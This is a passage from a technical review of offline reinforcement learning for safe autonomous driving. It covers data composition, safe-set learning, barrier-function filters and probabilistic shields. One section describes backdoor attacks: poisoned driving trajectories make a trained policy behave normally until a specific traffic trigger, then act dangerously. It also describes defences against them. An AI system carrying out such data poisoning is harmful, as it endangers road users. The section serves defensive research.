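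Noguchi and Yamamoto suspect that the Q-values explain the difference. Random data contain many absurd actions, such as swerving on a straight road, so driving straight looks good by comparison. In monotonous data, the same few actions keep ending in collisions, so their Q-values fall and the policy tends to stop. The researchers did not test this hypothesis separately.

These policies can be called cautious only in hazardous scenes. In ordinary traffic they collided more often than the fast ones. The policy trained on the least noisy data collided in 59.6% of drives, compared with 38.7% for the one trained on the noisiest VAD data. This may be because a car that stops for no reason gets hit by the car behind, especially if that car just replays its recorded path. A ranking by safety depends on which scenes the test contains.

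The effect of randomness is also less regular than the first four rows suggest. Mixing two noise levels gave fewer hazardous collisions than either level alone. Replacing about a twelfth of that mixture with random driving doubled the hazardous collision rate and added almost no distance. Adding VAD data with noise 0.1 to the two-level mixture should have made the data more monotonous, but it raised the rate to 51.2%. The study reports one result per mixture, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

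Another weakness of the pseudo-expert is that it ignores where other vehicles are now. *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) describes the general problem that a trajectory can be common in the data on its own but almost absent in combination with what the surrounding traffic did.

Suppose that in similar scenes 60% of drivers kept their lane and 40% changed lanes. A car in the next lane closed the gap 40% of the time when drivers kept their lane and 1% of the time when they changed lanes. In the current scene, the driver kept his lane and the other car closed the gap. A lane change looks nearly as well supported as staying if we consider only the driver's own trajectory. If we also consider that the other car closed the gap, staying is 60 times as well supported (0.6 × 0.4 against 0.4 × 0.01). The natural logarithm of that ratio is 4.1, of which 0.4 comes from the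 driver's own trajectory and 3.7 from the interaction.

Selim and colleagues limit both parts during training. They estimate the interaction part as the difference between the scores of two classifiers, one given all the trajectories and one given only the car's own. They report better driving in scenes with a lot of interaction, both in simulation and with a real truck. However, their measure also penalizes a lane change for which the other driver would have made room, because that driver closes the gap in the recording.

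### The share of crashes

Random driving proved more useful in an older experiment. In *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mirchevska, Werling and Boedecker (2022) collected about 500,000 decisions by a random policy in a highway simulator. They then varied the share of terminal samples, which are transitions where the car hits another vehicle or leaves the road, ending the drive.

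Policies trained without terminal samples never learned to avoid collisions and crashed after about five seconds. All the others completed the test, but those trained with too many terminal samples drove slowly. The best share of terminal samples was about 30%. Policies needed fewer examples to learn to stay on the road than to avoid other cars. About 4% of the data showed the car leaving the road, and about 26% showed collisions.

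Recordings of real traffic are close to the 0% case, but a policy trained on them won't necessarily fail in the same way. Mirchevska and colleagues' reward covers speed, smoothness and failure, but not closeness to other cars, so without terminal samples, nothing in their data marked a collision as bad. Guillen-Perez penalized short times to collision in his first study and small distances to other road users in *Mining the Long Tail*, so his policies could learn about danger from drives that ended safely. The 30% figure is therefore specific to one reward and one simulator, and is not a target for other datasets.

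The form of the actions also mattered. Each random action was a smooth trajectory that the car followed for one second. When the random policy instead chose throttle and steering every 0.2 seconds, it usually broke a steering or acceleration limit before the car had gained much speed. A policy trained on those data never learned to drive without failing. Random data are useful only if the random policy avoids failure long enough to reach informative situations.

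### Showing rare moments more often

Researchers cannot add crashes to a recording, but they can train more often on its difficult moments. *Mining the Long Tail* compares three ways of finding these moments. The first uses hand-written signs of danger, such as sudden braking or another vehicle on a converging path. The second trains five cloned policies on different parts of the data and picks out moments when their proposed actions disagree. The third picks out actions that human drivers seldom took.

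Guillen-Perez applied each method to single 0.1-second moments and to whole nine-second scenes, and used Conservative Q-learning for training in every case.

| What training favours | Collision | Left the road | Success | Ran a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform sampling) | 16.0% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 15.0% |
| Signs of danger, moments | 8.0% | 20.5% | 74.5% | 3.5% |
| Signs of danger, scenes | 11.5% | 25.5% | 72.0% | 5.0% |
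| Disagreement, moments | 5.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement, scenes | 8.5% | 22.0% | 75.0% | 3.0% |
| Rare actions, moments | 6.5% | 16.5% | 79.5% | 4.0% |
| Rare actions, scenes | 9.0% | 17.0% | 78.5% | 5.0% |

All six methods beat uniform sampling on every measure in the table. Sampling rare actions more often also works against conservatism's tendency to undervalue emergency manoeuvres, because training raises the value of the few recorded examples each time it repeats them.

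The differences among the best methods are less certain. Every rate in the table is a multiple of half a percentage point, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 test scenes unless the figures were rounded. If they came from 200 scenes, 5.5% and 6.5% would be 11 and 13 collisions. The results only partly support Guillen-Perez's conclusion that favouring whole scenes improves long-range planning. Favouring scenes increased progress along the route for two of the three methods but lowered the success rate for all three.

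Whatever the scoring method, resampling can repeat a near miss many times but cannot add the crash that nearly happened.

### Which algorithm suits which driver

The skill of the recorded driver also affects which algorithm works best. *AD4RL* (Lee, Eom and Kwon, 2024) tested seven algorithms on 19 datasets of about a million transitions each. One dataset holds NGSIM recordings of human driving on US Highway 101. The others come from artificial drivers, including a policy trained by trial and error and saved at different stages of training. The table gives average scores in simulated highway traffic for six of the algorithms. A higher score reflects faster driving, useful lane changes, safe gaps and fewer accidents.

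| Algorithm | Human drivers | Fully trained policy | Half fully trained, half random | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,202 | 1,566 | 963 | 622 |
| BCQ | 1,502 | 1,563 | 659 | 884 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 1,261 | 1,473 | 241 | −10 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 1,262 | 1,538 | 836 | 434 |
| EDAC | 1,253 | 1,219 | 1,262 | 1,267 |
| PLAS | 1,468 | 1,551 | 1,570 | 1,543 |

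BCQ and PLAS train a network to generate actions that resemble the recorded ones, then search the generated actions for the best one. EDAC trains many Q-networks and assigns lower values to actions on which their estimates differ.

When the recorded driver was a fully trained policy, cloning did as well as any other method because there was little to improve. On human data, BCQ scored 25% higher than cloning. Human drivers differ from one another and were not trying to maximize this reward, so an algorithm that can select among their actions has an advantage. Conservative Q-learning was only slightly better than cloning on human data and did very badly on data from a random policy. The random policy tried every kind of action but may have reached few useful situations, like the car with random throttle and steering in Mirchevska and colleagues' experiment.

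PLAS did badly where the road lost a lane, although it looks like the safest choice on the highway. When trained on a mixture of driving data from fully and partly trained policies, it scored 366 in the lane-loss scenario, while implicit Q-learning scored 1,257. EDAC's scores hardly depend on the data. It may have settled on one simple behaviour that earns a fair score in this traffic whatever data it learns from. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a policy learned much from its dataset. Lee and colleagues do not report collisions separately.

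### Good driving from wrong rewards

A policy can even do well when it is trained on wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained policies on standard robotics datasets after setting every reward to zero, replacing it with a random number or reversing its sign. Many of these policies still outperformed both the policy that had collected the data and one trained to imitate the data. This happened with five algorithms, including conservative and implicit Q-learning, on dozens of datasets.

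Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism, their general term for methods that mark down poorly supported actions, including conservatism. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, in which it maximizes whatever reward it receives while avoiding states and actions absent from the data. The constraint also covers all future steps, so an action that is common in the data still loses value if it tends to lead to states or actions that are not. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

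In the smallest example, an agent on a grid must reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stop if the agent touches the lava, and the longest ones end at the key. The algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action recorded n times, so an action recorded once loses ten times as much as one recorded 100 times. It also assumes the worst possible outcome after a recording ends. The agent therefore prefers the paths in the long recordings and reaches the key, even when trained with reversed rewards. An agent trained by behavior cloning fails because it copies bad paths as often as they appear in the data.

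Ordinary traffic recordings have a similar bias. They contain almost no crashes, so a policy that avoids unrecorded situations will also avoid many crashes, even without a collision penalty. This may have helped Guillen-Perez's first policy, which was trained without one. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. If a driving policy trained with all rewards set to zero collided just as rarely, the reward function would explain little of the low collision rate.

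Staying close to the data guarantees safety only if the data contain only safe states. Noguchi and Yamamoto's data are full of crashes, so staying close to them offers no protection, and the pseudo-expert has to supply the safe example. Recordings of tailgating that ended without a crash are a less obvious problem, because they make tailgating a supported behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that if the data are biased against what the user wants, even the correct reward will not produce the right behaviour.

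Broader data allow a better policy if the reward is right, but a flawed reward can do more harm with them. This calls into question the usual advice to collect data that are as varied as possible. The Toyota policies fit this pattern, because random data widened their choice of actions and made them worse in hazardous scenes.

### How much data, and in what sense efficient

An algorithm is sample-efficient if it reaches a given level of performance with little data. The four driving studies with a full set of results show efficiency only in looser senses. They don't measure sample efficiency itself, because each keeps the amount of data roughly constant and changes the data's contents or the algorithm.

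| Study | Data for each policy | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Noguchi and Yamamoto | 12 passes through the nuScenes training scenes | New simulation for every change of reward or setting |
| Mirchevska and colleagues | About 500,000 one-second decisions | A skilled driver to collect the data |
| Lee and colleagues | About 1 million transitions | Trial and error during training |
| *Mining the Long Tail* | Over 100,000 nine-second Waymo scenes | Training steps spent on uneventful driving |

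Noguchi and Yamamoto built the Toyota dataset by starting about six simulated drives in each 20-second scene on every pass through nuScenes's 700-scene training set. This produced roughly 50,000 drives in total. The streets all come from less than four hours of human driving, so the dataset has varied driving behaviour but few locations. Real datasets have the opposite shortage, because they consist mostly of expert actions and show little variety in behaviour. *CoIRL-AD* addresses this by training one policy to imitate and a separate one to maximize rewards, both offline.

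### When someone has tampered with the data

If a few thousand drives can change how a policy drives, someone with access to the dataset can change it on purpose, which is called data poisoning. Unlike an observation perturbation, which alters the inputs to a trained policy, data poisoning alters the data the policy learns from. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, showed in a simulator that planted trajectories can make an offline-trained policy drive almost normally until a particular traffic situation arises, then do something dangerous. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include that situation. It is realistic to assume an attacker could access the data, because developers often send recordings to outside companies for labelling.

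Chen and colleagues tried two defences. Smoothing the recorded trajectories before training greatly reduced failures when the planted behaviour was sudden braking, but did not prevent them when it was a sudden turn. The second defence, limiting the influence of each example and adding noise during training, had almost no effect.

Certified defences aim for a mathematical guarantee instead. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the recorded drives into separate groups, trains one policy on each and lets the policies vote. Adding or removing one drive affects only one group, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 to keep speed. Each switched vote can narrow the lead of 20 by two, so braking still wins after any nine additions or removals. Replacing a drive counts as one removal and one addition, so the vote withstands any four replacements.

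The drawback is that each policy learns from only a fiftieth of the data. The guarantee is also only that the action stays the same, so if the untampered policies would have voted for the wrong action, that action is still chosen. Wu and colleagues caution that the guarantee fails if an attacker can alter many drives or the training algorithm itself.

COPA requires a fixed list of actions, and its bound on total reward assumes that the same action always has the same result. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no small part of the data can change the result much. In their experiments, the certified loss of reward stays within 50% with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with up to 0.008% of the data for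 COPA.

This guarantee is consistent with the failure of noisy training in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because it covers only average reward. A planted behaviour that appears only in one traffic pattern can cause large losses there while barely changing the average. Keeping half the expected reward is also a weak guarantee for a car, since it does not limit how often the car crashes.

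## Learning the boundary of safe states from recorded data

A limit on average cost also permits occasional violations. Safe reinforcement learning usually assigns a cost to each violation and trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost of a drive at or below a chosen limit. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes on one drive in a hundred meets the limit. A state-wise constraint is stricter because it forbids violations at every step of every drive.

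In theory, limiting the average cost to zero would rule out safety violations. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* why this fails in practice. Costs are never negative, so the expected cost of a safe state must be exactly zero, but a neural network hardly ever outputs exactly zero. Small errors therefore make many safe states look unsafe. Their method, FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline RL), replaces expected cost with a quantity from control theory that is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, so small errors matter only near the boundary between the two.

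### A car that can no longer stop

Control theorists call the underlying theory Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It starts from a signed safety function h(s), which is positive if the state s violates the safety condition now and zero or negative if it does not. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be minus the gap in metres. The safety value V(s) is the worst h that the car will encounter if it acts as well as possible from now on:

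V(s) = min over policies of [max over present and future steps t of h(s_t)]

A state s belongs to the safe set if V(s) is zero or negative, which means that some sequence of actions avoids every future violation. A positive V(s) means that every sequence leads to a violation, even if none has happened yet.

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s on a slippery road, where it can brake at no more than 3 m/s², and cannot steer around an obstacle ahead. It needs 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 m to stop. With a gap of 45 m, full braking leaves 7.5 m to spare, so V is −7.5. With a gap of 30 m, h is −30 because the car has not yet hit the obstacle, but the stopping distance exceeds the gap by 7.5 m, so V is +7.5. Even with full braking, the car will hit the obstacle 2.8 seconds later at 6.7 m/s.

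The boundary of the safe set lies at 37.5 m for a speed of 15 m/s and at 16.7 m for 10 m/s, which correspond to times to collision of 2.5 and 1.7 seconds. A fixed time-to-collision threshold, such as the one in Guillen-Perez's reward, can therefore match the boundary at only one speed.

V has a short formula here because the car can only brake. For a car that also steers and skids, the standard method is to solve a differential equation on a grid of states. With six state variables and 100 values for each, the grid has a trillion points, so researchers estimate V from data instead.

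### The learning rule and its side effect

FISOR learns a hazard value Q(s, a), the worst future h if the car takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each recorded transition supplies a target for it:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max[h(s), V(s′)]

Unlike ordinary Q-learning, which adds up rewards, this rule keeps the worse of the present and future safety values. Repeated updates pass the value of a violation back to the states that lead to it. The discount factor γ, set slightly below 1, makes the updates converge to a single solution.

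Discounting also moves the boundary. In the braking example, with ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, the value at 30 m falls from 7.5 to 1.8, and the boundary shifts from 37.5 m to 31.8 m. A car with 35 m left would then count as safe even though it cannot stop in time. With γ = 0.999, the boundary is at 36.9 m.

V(s′) should be the lowest hazard value of any action in s′, but out-of-distribution actions may get falsely low values. FISOR therefore reverses the expectile of implicit Q-learning, so V averages over the recorded actions with more weight on low hazard values.

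### Emergency manoeuvres on a slippery road

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, applied this learning rule to a car that must swerve around an obstacle. Their safety function covers two dangers. The first part, h_env, measures the overlap between two rectangles that represent the car and the obstacle, and is negative while they are apart. The second, h_chassis, is negative while the car's sideways and turning motion is stable and positive once it is not. After scaling both to a similar size, the researchers combine them into a smooth maximum:

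h = (1/κ) ln(e^(κ h_env) + e^(κ h_chassis))

The parameter κ sets how closely the formula approximates the larger of the two parts. A state is acceptable only if both are negative, so a swerve that misses the obstacle but sends the car into a spin is still a violation.

Five professional test drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car, the Changan Deepal SL03, with a stationary obstacle ahead and varying speeds and distances. Jiang and colleagues then mirrored and shifted the recordings to obtain about 4.4 million transitions, with collisions in about 35% of the trajectories. These may not all be real impacts, because shifting a recording can turn a near miss into a collision in the data. The dataset still has many examples from both sides of the boundary, unlike recordings of ordinary traffic.

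The learned boundary matches the prediction from the braking example. As speed increases from 10 to 15 m/s, the unsafe region grows mainly in front of the obstacle. When the car points to one side, the region becomes lopsided.

The policy learned by trial and error in a simulator, not through offline RL. It only steers, while a separate controller regulates the speed. During training, the learned V supplied the cost, which was zero inside the safe set and rose to 1 outside it. Training limited the expected total of that cost, so Jiang and colleagues combined a state-wise boundary with an average constraint. Nothing checks the policy's actions against the boundary on the road, so the boundary does not act as a verification layer.

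In the simulated test, an obstacle stood at the 40 m mark on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, which allows braking at about 3 m/s². The car had to pass it and return to its lane. The table shows averages over ten random seeds.

| Source of the training cost | No collision | Reached the target | Highest V in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned V | 100% | 100% | −0.019 |
| Present h only | 100% | 70% | −0.001 |
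| Learned V, with a simpler rule for weighting the cost | 100% | 90% | −0.017 |

Every version avoided the obstacle, so the experiment cannot show that the learned boundary prevents collisions. The improvement was in recovering afterwards without leaving the road or turning too far. If each seed had one test run, 70% is seven runs out of ten, which is weak evidence of a difference. The last column is also a biased measure because the network that computes V supplied the training cost for two of the three policies.

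Jiang and colleagues then drove the manoeuvre in the real car at about 15 m/s with its electronic stability control switched off. They compared the policy with a conventional system that plans a collision-free path and follows it. Both avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy was smoother, with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s against 1.24 m/s and a peak steering angle of 5.0 degrees against 11.3. They report one such comparison, which shows that the policy transfers to a real car but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

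### Training the whole policy offline

FISOR uses the boundary to train the policy itself from recorded data. Inside the safe set, it clones recorded actions, with more weight on those that earn a high reward and none on those with a positive hazard value. Outside the set, it ignores the reward and favours actions that keep the violation small. When Zheng and colleagues removed this second rule, the cost in one robot task rose from 0.26 to 4.61 times the permitted limit. The policy is a diffusion model that generates 16 candidate actions at each step, and the system executes the one with the lowest hazard value.

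Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that supplies recordings of safe and unsafe behaviour in simulated tasks. Nine of the tasks use the driving simulator MetaDrive, one for each combination of three levels of road difficulty and three traffic densities. The car incurs costs for collisions and for leaving the road. Rewards are scaled so that the worst drive in the dataset scores 0 and the best scores 1.

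DSRL counts a policy as safe if its average cost per drive stays within a limit, so it evaluates state-wise methods by the average standard they were designed to replace. FISOR met the limit in every task, but its average cost in MetaDrive was 1.25 per drive, so it did not achieve the zero violations its objective requires.

### Two corrections from November 2026

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, by Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), keeps FISOR's boundary but changes how the policy learns from it. FISOR weights recorded actions exponentially, as implicit Q-learning does. If the factor in the exponent is 3, overestimating an action by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20, so a few errors can dominate training. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of a training step grows exponentially with such errors under this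 weighting, whereas under their method, FOCAL, it grows only in proportion to the variance of the errors.

FOCAL trains a network that turns random numbers into an action in one pass. Training keeps the output close to the recorded action but shifts it towards higher reward in safe states and towards lower hazard in unsafe ones. After training, FOCAL narrows the range of the random numbers as the state approaches the boundary, so the network produces more typical actions there. With a simulated walking robot, FOCAL took 1.4 seconds to run 1,000 steps, while FISOR, which uses a diffusion model, took about 18.

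Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, correct the boundary itself. Discounting shrinks the values of distant dangers, so small network errors can flip their sign. FISOR's zero threshold is also inexact. For example, the safety function that Keswani and colleagues adopted from FISOR is −1 for a state without a violation and 25 for one with a violation. If half the recorded actions in a state have a hazard value of −1 and half have 25, FISOR's weighting of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.9 × (V + 1) = 0.1 × (25 − V), so V is 1.6. Because this is above zero, the state counts as unsafe, although half of the recorded actions were harmless.

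Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, replaces the value with a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a state belongs to a set. The first set contains every state without a violation. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action leads to a state in the previous set, so the set after k rounds contains the states from which the car can stay safe for k more steps. In the braking example with ten steps a second, the car at 30 m drops out in round 28, just before a rule that looks 27 steps ahead could detect the crash. The labels are always 0 or 1, so they don't shrink when the danger is further away.

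MoViL never restores a state that it wrongly removes from the safe set, and the error can cause it to remove states that lead there too. It therefore keeps every recorded state whose recording stayed safe for the required number of steps. It keeps any other state only if an estimated 10% or more of the recorded actions from it lead back into the set. As a result, it may remove a state that has a safe action if too few drivers took that action.

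Wang and Zhang checked the result on a simple simulated car that circles an obstacle, for which the true safe set can be computed numerically on a grid. MoViL's safe set overlapped with the true one by 99.3%, compared with 94.5% for FISOR. FISOR wrongly excluded 5.5% of the safe states but admitted no unsafe ones. MoViL excluded only 0.6% of the safe states but admitted 0.4% of the unsafe ones, which is the more dangerous error for a car.

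The table shows average results on the nine MetaDrive tasks. Costs per drive are the reported ratios multiplied by each study's limit, which is 10 for Wang and Zhang and 5 for the others.

| Method | Study | Reward | Cost divided by limit | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Zheng and colleagues | 0.40 | 3.21 | 16 |
| FISOR | Zheng and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| FOCAL | Keswani and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
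| FISOR | Wang and Zhang | 0.40 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| MoViL | Wang and Zhang | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

When tested in the same study, MoViL earned higher rewards at lower cost than FISOR. FOCAL earned higher rewards than FISOR on the robot tasks, but in driving its reward was almost the same and its cost nearly three times as high. One likely reason is that FISOR executes the candidate action with the lowest hazard, while FOCAL executes the one with the highest reward among those it classifies as safe, which leaves less safety margin. FISOR's cost per drive differs threefold between the studies, so comparisons across them are unreliable.

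### From a boundary to a filter

MoViL also works as a verification layer. It checks the action of a cloned policy and, if the check fails, switches to the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. A control barrier function gives a more gradual correction. It is a function B(s) that is zero or positive in safe states, the opposite sign to V, and it limits how fast the car may approach the boundary:

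rate of change of B + k × B ≥ 0

B may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative. In the braking example, B is the gap minus the stopping distance, and an acceleration u changes it at a rate of −v(1 + u/3), where v is the speed. If k is 1 per second and v is 15 m/s, a gap of 60 m makes B 22.5 m, and the condition permits any acceleration up to 1.5 m/s². At 45 m it requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or more, and at 37.5 m it requires the full 3 m/s².

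The filter executes the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter allows it at 60 m, but at 45 m it brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead. At 30 m the condition requires braking at 4.5 m/s², which is more than this car can do, so no available action satisfies it. With several controls, such as steering and braking, finding the closest action requires solving a small optimization problem called a quadratic program.

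Finding a valid B for a realistic vehicle is hard. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns B from recorded data using FISOR's update with the signs reversed, and adds the resulting filter to a cloned policy. The filter must also predict how each action changes B, so a second network is trained to model the vehicle's motion. In a simulated test with a fixed obstacle, the cloned policy alone stayed safe in 48.9% of episodes, FISOR in 95.8% and the filtered policy in 98.3%. Using the true equations of motion in the filter raised its result to 99.5%, which suggests that the learned motion model caused most of the remaining failures.

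*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) addresses states that the data do not cover. An ordinary learned barrier may give such a state a high safety score by accident, and the filter will then let the car go there. During training, the method samples random actions in each safe recorded state, predicts where they lead, and lowers the scores of those destinations through a soft maximum. This is similar to how conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unrecorded actions. Unlike conservative Q-learning, the method does not also raise the score of the recorded next state, because the safety labels should determine that score.

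The filter was tested in a simulated navigation task where the policy's only input is a small overhead image. The table gives the averages over 50 runs for each of two cloned policies.

| Filter | Collided | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 95% |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 11% | 73% |
| Conservative barrier | 0% | 90% |

Even with no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate could still be about 3%. When the conservative barrier was used with a third, hand-designed controller, 4% of runs ended in a collision. Like conservative Q-learning, the barrier can also rule out an unfamiliar manoeuvre when it is the only safe option.

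### Errors where the data are thin

All of these methods replace an exact boundary with a neural estimate, so theorems about the exact boundary do not apply to the estimate. Tayal and colleagues say that their barrier is not a formally verified certificate, and Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee either. Keswani and colleagues measured the errors of their hazard network in three robot tasks. At 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps later followed by a violation, the network had classified the executed action as safe. Some of these classifications may have been correct at the time, with a later mistake causing the violation. They did not repeat the measurement for driving.

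In three robot tasks, FOCAL was also retrained on only the 20% of recordings with the lowest cost. It still met the cost limit, but lost between 40% and 70% of its reward in two of the tasks. Even these recordings contained violations, because fewer than 3% of the originals had none. That was too few to train on, so the experiment could not test learning from careful driving alone.

If no recording contains a violation, h is −1 in every state. The target is therefore (1 − γ) × (−1) + γ × (−1) = −1 everywhere, and the network learns that every state is safe. MoViL would likewise label every state 1. A safety function based on distance shows how close the recorded cars came to a violation, but it never turns positive either, so the zero boundary lies entirely in states whose values the network has to guess. The large traffic datasets are close to this case. Jiang and colleagues avoided it by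 having professionals deliberately drive to the limit, which yields a boundary for one car and one stationary obstacle.

The training also gives more weight to states near the boundary, where accuracy matters most. But it uses the network's current estimate to locate the boundary, so a dangerous state that the network wrongly rates as very safe gets less weight.

Jiang and colleagues' safety value also omits road friction. Its inputs are the car's motion and the obstacle's relative position and heading. If friction halves, the stopping distance in the braking example doubles to 75 m, but a boundary learned without friction as an input does not change. Jiang and colleagues plan to extend the method to varying friction, moving obstacles and uncertain measurements. Filters built from known vehicle physics can include friction as an explicit assumption, and shields with statistical guarantees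 at least quantify the risk that a learned boundary is wrong.

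## A shield computed from the dataset itself

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) quantify the risk that a safety check learned from data is wrong. They count what followed each action in a fixed dataset and calculate how far the true probabilities could lie from the observed frequencies. They then use the worst case in that range to compute a shield, which removes risky actions before an offline algorithm chooses among the rest.

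### Shields that need a model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shielding to reinforcement learning. Engineers write the safety rule as a logical formula and supply a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. An algorithm treats the task as a game against the surroundings and finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield forbids only actions that could lead out of these states. It either gives the policy a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden action after the policy proposes it.

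Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve adds up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, although an overflow is still seconds away. They also shielded a toy car that circles a block in a 480-by-480-pixel image. Computing the shield took two seconds, and the shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Unlike these walls, other drivers move, and a rule that must hold whatever they do may leave the car no permitted action.

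Later shields are probabilistic. They permit an action if the chance of a violation stays below a limit. To compute that chance, they need the probability of every transition, which nobody knows for real traffic. Galesloot and colleagues estimate these probabilities from data.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose a car is close behind a slower one. In this state, recorded drivers braked 10,000 times and kept their speed 100 times, and nobody crashed. The observed crash frequency is zero for both actions, but 100 uneventful cases are much weaker evidence than 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin η around each observed frequency:

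η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

Here N is the number of times drivers took the action in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. Galesloot and colleagues accept a 10% chance that any interval in the whole model is wrong, and divide it equally among all the transitions. In a model with 100 transitions, δ is 0.001 and ln(2/δ) is 7.6. The margin is then 0.195 for keeping speed and 0.0195 for braking, so the true chance of a crash could be as high as 19.5% and 1.95% respectively. (Galesloot and colleagues also add a small prior count to every possible outcome, which this example leaves out.)

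The margins widen slowly as the required confidence rises, because δ sits inside a logarithm. Reducing the overall error probability from 10% to one in a million would widen them by only 59%. Halving the margins, however, takes four times as many observations.

A Markov decision process with an interval for each probability is an interval MDP, the simplest kind of robust MDP. Suilen, Badings and colleagues trace the idea back to interval Markov chains and describe it as a game in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks the probabilities that harm the agent most. These probabilities must stay within the intervals and add up to 1.

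An interval MDP uses the worst-case transition probabilities for each state and action separately, so it can combine an icy road when the car brakes with a dry one when the car accelerates. This makes the calculation fast, but the result is more pessimistic than that of a model in which the same road surface affects every action.

### The worst-case chance of getting through

The safety requirement is to reach a target state without first entering an unsafe one. Let W be the worst-case chance of doing so. It is 1 in a target state and 0 in an unsafe state, and everywhere else it follows from two equations:

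W(s) = max over actions a of W(s, a)

W(s, a) = min over permitted probabilities p of Σ p(s′) W(s′)

If each action in the example leads either to a crash or to a target state with a clear road, braking has a W of 0.9805 and keeping speed has a W of 0.805. The state's W is the higher of the two, 0.9805.

The algorithm passes these values back to earlier states. Suppose that drivers who were further behind accelerated 1,000 times, ending up in the close state 900 times and on a clear road 100 times. The margin is 0.062, so in the worst case the chance of ending up close rises from 0.9 to 0.962. Accelerating therefore has a W of 0.038 × 1 + 0.962 × 0.9805, or about 0.981. Existing software repeats such updates until the values stop changing.

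The shield allows an action if W(s, a) exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the permitted risk. With θ = 0.1, it allows braking but rejects keeping speed, although keeping speed never caused a crash in the data. With θ = 0.2, it allows both. Like conservative Q-learning, the shield can reject an action just because it is rare in the data, but the shield's reason is explicit, and more data can reverse the decision.

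Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 90%, every action the shield keeps also meets the limit under the true probabilities. The proof assumes that at least one action passes the shield's test in every state. Where none passes, they keep the least bad action and any others nearly as good, so the car can still act, but the limit is no longer guaranteed.

### Improving on the recorded driver

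The offline algorithm then looks for a better policy among the remaining actions. This is safe policy improvement: with high probability, the new policy's total reward must be no more than a small amount ζ below that of the *baseline*, the policy that produced the data. "Safe" here refers to total reward, so a policy can improve on a reckless baseline and still drive recklessly.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed SPIBB, the method that Galesloot and colleagues build on. SPIBB changes the baseline only where the data contain enough observations. Suppose drivers in some state braked 18 times, kept their speed 9 times and changed lanes 3 times, and the method requires more than 7 observations. The new policy must still change lanes 10% of the time, because 3 observations are too few to judge that action. It can give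 the other 90% to either braking or keeping speed, whichever has the higher Q-value.

SPIBB therefore copies a rare manoeuvre at its recorded frequency even if the manoeuvre is dangerous. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can choose rare actions less often than the baseline, but not more often. This variant lost SPIBB's guarantee but was even safer in their experiments.

The shield closes this gap differently. If the shield rejects the lane change, Galesloot and colleagues set that action's probability to zero and divide its 10% equally between the two permitted actions. The baseline then brakes with 65% probability and keeps speed with 35%, and the improved policy always takes the better of the two actions.

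For recorded traffic, the baseline is the behaviour of human drivers, and the exact probabilities of their actions are unknown. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove that SPIBB still has a safety bound when these probabilities are estimated from the data. Galesloot and colleagues use such estimates in all their experiments.

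The guarantee on reward needs far more data than anyone has. The number of observations required for each state and action is

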